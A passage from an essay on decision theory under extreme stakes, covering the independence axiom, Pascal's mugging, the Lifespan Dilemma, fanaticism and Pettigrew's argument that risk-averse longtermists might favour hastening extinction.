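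Readers denied in several replies that this agent breaks the axiom. One pointed out that in the compounding case it makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence by definition. When the process changes, the agent's best policy changes, but its goal doesn't. The author answered that the two agents differ when payoffs add up. With $150, for example, a logarithmic agent refuses Samuelson's bet, while the essay's agent accepts it. The critic replied that an agent taking bets this large relative to its wealth risks ruin, which is a poor way to maximise growth. Another reader thought the theory breaks completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of process, so the theory gives no way to compare a gamble of one kind with a gamble of the other.

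The critics have the stronger argument. The independence axiom is about rankings of probability distributions over outcomes. If the agent's ranking also depends on the process that produced the distribution, the axiom doesn't apply to it until someone redescribes the outcomes. If the process stays fixed, the agent maximises an ordinary expectation. As one reader pointed out, the missing evidence is a case where the growth-rate agent sticks to a plan that it would reject if it looked only at what could still happen. Compounding doesn't provide such a case, because an agent with logarithmic utility that can repeat the same favourable bet stakes the same fraction of its wealth each time, whatever happened before.

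The essay's other example is updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on LessWrong. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy for responding to every possible observation, then sticks to it. The essay quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who argued that every argument for utility functions assumes an agent stops caring about the possible worlds its observations have ruled out. An updateless agent keeps caring about them, much as Machina's agent keeps counting the tickets that can no longer come up.

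A reader replied that such an agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses its policy. It maximises the expectation of a numerical utility function over whole policies instead of individual acts. Its separate acts may look inconsistent to an observer who expects it to consider only what lies ahead. In Hammond's terms, it has given up consequentialism, which doesn't by itself require it to violate independence. A resolute p² agent also chooses a whole policy at the start, but that choice violates independence.

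## Single gambles with extreme stakes

Armstrong's arguments from trade and from aggregation both depend on the agent facing more than one gamble. An exploiter has to make more than one offer, and spread averages out only if the agent takes many risks of comparable size. *In conclusion* therefore recommends expected utility only for "nearly all your decisions". When a gamble comes once and its stakes are far larger than those of any other the agent will face, Armstrong thinks expected utility is one option among several.

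His own example was the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He estimated that its expected utility grew much faster than its budget, which would make lottery tickets a good investment, but he would have been dismayed if the institute had bought them. A reader replied that if the institute needed some fixed sum to succeed, maximising expected utility would mean maximising its chance of reaching that sum, and lottery tickets are a poor way to do that.

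### The four cases

- Pascal's mugging: a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous good in return. In the version told by Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, he offers to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised good is large enough, its expected value exceeds the price.
- The Lifespan Dilemma: someone repeatedly offers the agent a much longer life in exchange for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story with the same structure. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.
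- A St Petersburg game paid in utility: a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the agent gets 2ⁿ units if that happens on toss n. Each possible value of n adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite.
- A risk to all humanity: Armstrong's example is a rogue AI. The probability need not be tiny, but a catastrophe of this kind could happen only once.

An agent that maximises the mean of an unbounded underlying utility pays the mugger, accepts all the devil's trades and would give any finite amount to play the St Petersburg game.

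### Promises and threats

For these cases Armstrong favours a quasi-utility function with a penalty on "monstrously large standard deviations". As the free ticket showed, the rule that subtracts half a standard deviation turns down any prize with a chance below 20%, so the agent ignores the mugger's promise whatever its size. Under the p² rule, the mugger can still succeed by promising a larger prize. At a chance of one in a million, an expected-utility maximiser needs a prize worth a million times the price, and the p² agent needs one worth a million million times the price. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough promise also works against every rank-dependent rule with unbounded utility, because a chance p of a prize worth u scores r(p)u, which grows without limit as u increases unless r(p) is zero.

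A mugger can also make a threat, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version of the story. The table shows the most each agent would pay to get a one-in-a-million chance of a gain, or to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a loss.

| Rule | To have the chance of winning a million | To have the chance of winning any prize | To remove the chance of losing a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | No limit | 1 |
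| Gul, β = 2 | 0.33 | No limit | 3 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 0.000001 | No limit | 2 |
| Mean − 0.5 standard deviations | Nothing | Nothing | 501 |
| Mean − variance/300 | Nothing | 0.000075 | 3,334 |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 998,618 |
| Median (lower) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Except for the median, the rules that protect an agent from a mugger's promises leave it extremely vulnerable to threats. The half-standard-deviation agent would pay 501 times the expected loss, because a small chance of disaster adds as much to the spread as an equal chance of a windfall. The exponential agent would give up nearly the whole million. Armstrong says his proposal solves all his examples to his satisfaction, but a penalty on spread makes a mugger's threats more effective. Beckstead and Thomas note that, within expected utility theory, an agent can limit the influence of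 tiny chances of terrible outcomes only by being strongly risk-*seeking* about them, whereas a penalty on spread makes an agent risk-averse.

The devil's trades also give a mixed result. The p² agent accepts all 50,000. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation stops after 1,608, when its chance of living at all has fallen to about 20%. To stop at 90%, it would have to subtract three standard deviations.

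### A penalty that fades

Armstrong wants the penalty to weaken as extreme gambles become common, so that the agent's choices converge to those of an expected-utility maximiser. He gives no formula, but the half-standard-deviation rule already behaves this way when independent gambles are combined. If free tickets each have a chance p of the same prize, the agent accepts a bundle only if it contains more than about 1/(4p) tickets, which is 250,000 when p is one in a million.

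If each ticket costs half its expected value, the agent needs about a million of them, enough to expect one win. The p² agent needs about 1.12 million. So aggregation starts to favour long shots roughly when the agent can expect one of them to pay off, and someone who meets a mugger once is far from that point. Armstrong accepts that an agent that expected to meet the mugger an astronomical number of times would have to use expected utility.

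Background risk doesn't make up for the lack of repetition, because the half-standard-deviation agent still refuses long shots whose prize is more than about four times the standard deviation of the background risk, just as it refused the free 1% ticket.

Armstrong gives a practical test for when extreme events have become ordinary. An agent can keep its penalty as long as it can easily avoid money pumps by watching for them, and it should switch to expected utility once this becomes too complicated. The test fits the one-off cases well, but agents differ in what they find complicated, so two agents with the same values could switch at different times.

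### When the standard deviation is infinite

The St Petersburg game has an infinite mean and an infinite standard deviation, so the half-standard-deviation rule gives it no score at all. One way to assign a score is to end the game after a fixed number of tosses, with no prize if they are all heads, and then raise the limit. With a limit of n tosses, the score is

n − ½√(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 − n²).

This is 0.5 for one toss and rises to about 2.1 for four. It is negative from seven tosses on, and at twenty it is about −704. Allowing more tosses only adds chances to win, yet the agent would pay more and more to avoid playing. If the agent values the full game at the limit of these scores, it treats a game it can't lose as infinitely bad.

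The p² rule does better here because it scores the game at the expected value of the worse of two plays, which is 3. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the score is infinite again. An agent that accepts this score prefers the game to every prize the game can pay. Whatever it wins, it would pay a fee to exchange the prize for another play, and it knows this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that problems of this kind arise for any theory that lets tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh guaranteed gains, whether or not it is a version of expected utility.

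### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers call that willingness fanaticism, or recklessness. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any probability above zero and any sure amount of value, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure amount. The paper's main example is a donor whose $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future.

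Most people find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson argues that their intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also considers an argument by the philosopher Bradley Monton, similar to Armstrong's, that people can't rely on long-run averages to justify long shots because they live only once. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but not for moral choices, because countless other agents also affect how the world goes, and a policy of taking long shots can produce good results across all of them. His reply has the same problem as Zhao's argument about disease agencies, because an agent that can't influence the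 others may still prefer the safer option.

The devil's trades are the simplest positive argument for accepting such gambles. If a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for some slight proportional drop in its probability, and preferences are transitive, then a long enough series of trades leads an agent to prefer a tiny chance of a huge prize to a sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be reckless, non-transitive or what they call timid, meaning that it sometimes refuses a tiny drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

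Wilkinson then argues that timidity has worse consequences than it first appears to. If multiplying every payoff by the same positive number never changes a ranking, then a theory that isn't fanatical must at some point be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. The half-standard-deviation rule, for example, has a jump at 20%, so it ranks a 20.01% chance of one extra minute of life above a 19.99% chance of a billion years. The variance rule and the exponential curve avoid the jump, but their rankings change when the payoffs are scaled up. Wilkinson finds this change unacceptable when the payoffs measure moral value.

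Timid theories can also make a choice depend on remote events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine another galaxy that may contain many flourishing lives, whatever the agent does. They show that a timid theory sometimes allows the agent to reject a project in its own galaxy in favor of one that would create a trillionth as many lives with a trillionth of the probability. This can happen when the larger project would succeed only if the other galaxy is already flourishing.

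Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology Objection, is that people who reject fanaticism may have to rank options differently from how they already know they would rank them after learning more. An agent that violates independence can do this with ordinary stakes. Suppose the half-standard-deviation agent's only background risk is its uncertainty about how much good there was in ancient India. If this uncertainty has a standard deviation above 62.5, the agent accepts Samuelson's bet. But it knows that it would refuse the bet if a historian told it the exact amount of good, whatever that amount was.

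This is a real problem, but accepting fanaticism doesn't remove it. The p² agent is fanatical, and it behaves the same way if its uncertainty is normally distributed and large enough. The objection also relies on something close to event-wise dominance, which anyone who drops the independence axiom has already rejected. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* similarly argues that the more general problems for moderate views are problems for fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends the intermediate view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

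### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton has recently defended it. Kosonen (2023) describes the motivation in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. If huge numbers of people might live in the future, even a tiny probability of affecting how their lives go outweighs everything an act does in the near term, and a theory that lets such probabilities determine what we should do seems wrong.

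In the simplest version, the agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. But any outcome becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and the agent would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small slice of probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. It uses the slices only to break ties. This is an extreme rank-dependent rule, with an r that is almost flat near 0 and near 1.

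Either version breaks the independence axiom and so exposes the agent to exploitation. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below one in a million. It owns a ticket that pays a million units if two events happen in sequence, the first with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the second with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The combined chance is one in ten million, so the agent treats the ticket as worthless.

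1. An exploiter offers to swap it for a ticket that pays 1 unit if the first event happens, for a fee of 0.0005. The new ticket has an expected value of 0.001, so the agent accepts.
2. If the first event happens, the original ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a million. The agent no longer ignores this chance and values it at 100 units, so it will give up its 1 unit and pay up to 99 more to get the ticket back.

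The agent has then paid two fees and holds the ticket it started with. If the first event doesn't happen, it has paid the first fee for nothing. Foresight and resolute choice help only as much as they did with the Allais tickets.

Kaczmarek proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. He compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but snow, unlike interdimensional magic, fits what we believe about the world. He suggests that an agent may ignore an outcome if it could occur only under theories of the world that the agent hardly believes at all. This explains why people might dismiss the mugger but play the warlord's game. The proposal doesn't help with the St Petersburg game, where a long run of heads is improbable but not outlandish.

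No form of discounting has much effect when a decision slightly changes a probability that is already substantial. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the agent can lower it by one in a million. Neither outcome is improbable, so an agent that discounts tails values the change at almost exactly its expected benefit. The half-standard-deviation agent would pay about 1.67 times the expected benefit. The amount either agent will pay rises without limit as the stakes grow. This matters for Armstrong's fourth case, because many people who worry about a risk to humanity don't think its probability is tiny.

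### Risk aversion and human extinction

Longtermists hold that securing a long and good future for humanity is the most urgent priority, largely because so much expected value depends on it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts their way of valuing outcomes but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rank-dependent rule. He models four possible futures, with one unit of utility equal to a year of extraordinarily happy life.

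| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower or raise the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering it adds about a billion units of expected utility but reduces the score under the p² rule by about 18 million, so the agent should pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew reports this result for r(p) = pᵏ with any k above 1.5, though with his numbers any k above about 1.41 is enough. The long happy future has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, so a cautious agent gives it almost no weight, while giving the worst outcome more weight than its probability.

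An agent using the half-standard-deviation rule, the penalty Armstrong favours for extreme cases, also prefers to hasten extinction, but for a worse reason. Preventing extinction lowers its score by about 79 billion, almost entirely because a slightly higher chance of the *happy* future increases the standard deviation. If the miserable future were impossible, every alternative to extinction would be an improvement, yet this agent would still prefer to hasten extinction, while the p² agent would want to prevent it.

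Buchak has argued that this applies even to donors who aren't risk-averse, because when we choose for others whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She suggests that giving the worse half of the outcomes five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. For r(p) = pᵏ, this means a k of about 2.6, well above what Pettigrew's argument requires.

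Pettigrew thinks her principle is too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious shouldn't determine what we do for them. He would give extra weight to the more cautious people affected, but only when harm is possible. His example is a climber who leads a roped party of eight and can't consult the others. If three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks the leader should turn back. Applied to the future of humanity, his view could require even bold donors to favour extinction. He doesn't endorse that conclusion. Many people will take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or the ethics behind them, but he remains agnostic.

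Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support this argument. He gives the Allais lotteries to two people, who both prefer the sure million to 1B, and 2B to 2A. One plan gives the first person the sure million and the second person 2B. The other gives them 1B and 2A. Mogensen arranges the tickets so that the two plans always produce the same pair of prizes, though not always for the same person. A cautious rule applied to total welfare therefore ranks the plans equally, but both people prefer the first. Anyone who wants to respect their attitudes should choose the first plan, and so must assess each person's prospects separately before combining them.

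That method fails for extinction, because most of the people affected will exist only if humanity survives. Someone has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist, so their prospects have no risk-weighted value. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then the principle has almost no implications for the distant future. We could also count non-existence as zero welfare, but Mogensen doesn't find that credible.

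Pettigrew answers that only the choice of r has to be justifiable to the people affected, since morality may settle the utilities and evidence may settle the probabilities. Mogensen replies that two people who both prefer the first plan would hardly accept this as a reason for choosing the second. His reply seems right, and it removes the main reason for imposing caution on a donor who doesn't share it. It doesn't affect a donor who is personally cautious about the total, but for that donor the case for extinction depends heavily on Pettigrew's guess about the probability of the miserable future. Under the p² rule, preventing extinction is better if that probability is below about one in 100 million, a tenth of what he assumes.
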